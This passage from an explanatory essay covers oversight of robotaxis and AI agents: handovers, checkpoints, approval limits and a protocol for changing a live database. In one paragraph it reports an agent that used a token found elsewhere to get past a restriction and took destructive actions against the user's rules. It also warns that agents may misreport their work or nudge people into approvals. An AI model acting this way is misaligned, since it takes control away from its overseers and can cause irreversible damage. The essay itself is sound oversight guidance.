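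The Law Commissions had warned in 2022 that operators would need enough staff for peak demand, not just average demand. Waymo chose to reduce demand by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they need confirmation less often. This makes sense if most confirmations added nothing, but it also removes a check. Faster answers might not have cleared the streets either. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody may have needed to move particular cars first.

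Remote staff can be more useful when they don't have to respond within seconds. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

This third strategy looks strongest for emergencies on the road, because nobody has to go from reading to steering in ten seconds. It also requires the most capable technology, and its failures can spread across a fleet. A carmaker might sensibly combine the strategies in a car that handles emergencies itself, gives several minutes' notice before a planned exit, and shares the steering briefly as the driver takes over.

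### Handing work back from an AI agent

An AI agent can usually stop more easily than a car, but stopping can still do harm. If the developer in the online shop halts her agent after 90 of 212 refunds, the accounts no longer match, and it may be unclear which customers are still waiting.

In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and identified six design features that regulators could require. One is a way to transfer control, which they divide into interruption (pausing or stopping the agent) and takeover (doing some of the work oneself). They note that designers must decide whether an interrupted agent should abort immediately, finish its current step or undo what it has done. The safest default is probably to finish or undo the smallest piece of work that leaves the records consistent, unless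 that work is itself causing the damage.

The person taking over then needs the equivalent of an I-PASS handover that lists what the agent has completed, what is half-finished, what it was about to do and what might go wrong. The list of completed actions should come from the system's logs, because the agent's own account may be incomplete or wrong. The person taking over can restate the next step before continuing, as the incoming doctor does in I-PASS.

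Checkpoints make mistakes easier to undo. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the work at a known moment, and a rollback restores it. Rollbacks work well for code and fairly well for databases, but they can't unsend an email, so an agent should leave actions that can't be undone until last.

Approval requests should be rare enough for people to read them. A company can let an agent make reversible changes freely and require approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Feng and colleagues favour letting users set such rules themselves, but warn that an agent might subtly nudge people towards approving. They are also cautious about "watch mode", in which an agent works on a sensitive site, such as a bank's, only under the user's direct supervision. The user's presence doesn't prove that she is paying attention, just as a driver's hands on the wheel don't prove that he is.

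The number of agents per supervisor needs a limit too. A rough calculation is:

Review time needed per hour = agents × requests per agent per hour × minutes per request

If ten agents each make four requests an hour and each request takes three minutes to review, they need 120 minutes of review every hour, twice what one person could do without a break. A person who can spend half of each hour on reviews can supervise two of these agents. These numbers are invented, and there is no established safe ratio for agents or robotaxis. A company can measure its own figures and should leave spare capacity for bad days.

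Somebody also has to be in charge of stopping the work. Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations must explicitly assign people to oversight and train them. For an agent, this means a named person on each shift who can stop it without asking permission, and a named replacement when that person's shift ends.

An agent must accept being stopped. If it meets a restriction, it should give up or ask for help. The PocketOS agent instead used a token it had found elsewhere. A written rule may not be enough to stop an agent, since this one also broke Cursor's rule against destructive actions the user had not requested.

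Feng and colleagues catalogued designs but did not measure whether they prevent harm, so their proposals still need testing. They suggest that regulators start with features that companies have little commercial reason to build, such as a display that shows whether an agent's sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain its actions, is still intact.

### Changing a live database

Suppose the shop's agent has worked out which 212 payment records to mark for refund and now needs to change the live database. The developer supervises it, a database engineer controls access, and a manager decides the refund policy. The following protocol is one way to apply these ideas. The last column shows who should answer for each step within the project, which may differ from who is legally liable.

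| Step | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits | The manager writes down the refund policy and names the developer as supervisor. The agent can read the live database but not change it. | Manager |
| Rehearse | The agent makes the change on a copy, and the developer checks the result. | Developer |
| Prepare a way back | The engineer makes a backup, stores it separately and checks that it can be restored. | Database engineer |
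| Request approval | The request shows the exact command, sample records before and after, the other programs that use those records, and how to undo the change. | Agent's supplier, for making the request accurate |
| Confirm | The developer types in which records she expects to change and how many. A mismatch cancels the request. | Developer |
| Grant access | The engineer issues a permission that covers only this command and expires after 15 minutes. | Database engineer |
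| Make the change | The database changes all 212 records or none. The developer watches and can stop it. | Developer |
| Check | A colleague compares the records with the bank's before any money or emails go out. | Colleague |
| Close | The engineer withdraws access and confirms to the developer that the agent can no longer change anything. The system keeps a log of each decision. | Database engineer |

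The "all or none" rule uses a standard feature of databases called a transaction. The database treats a group of changes as provisional until a final command makes them permanent. If the changes turn out to affect 2,120 records instead of 212, the software cancels the transaction and the records stay as they were. A transaction protects only what is inside the database, so the refunds and emails wait for the colleague's check.

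If the developer doesn't answer the approval request, the agent must not go ahead. But waiting isn't safe either, because the shop is still charging some people twice. The manager should decide in advance that the shop will stop taking card payments if nobody replies within, say, 30 minutes. The engineer can build a switch for this that is separate from the agent, so the agent never needs permission to change the payment system.

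The protocol can still produce a wrong result, for example if nine of the 212 customers really did place the same order twice. If the manager's policy didn't cover repeat orders, the mistake began with the manager. If the policy covered them and one of the sample records plainly showed a repeat order, the developer should have caught it. If that information wasn't visible in the request, she had little chance of catching it, and the supplier should explain why.
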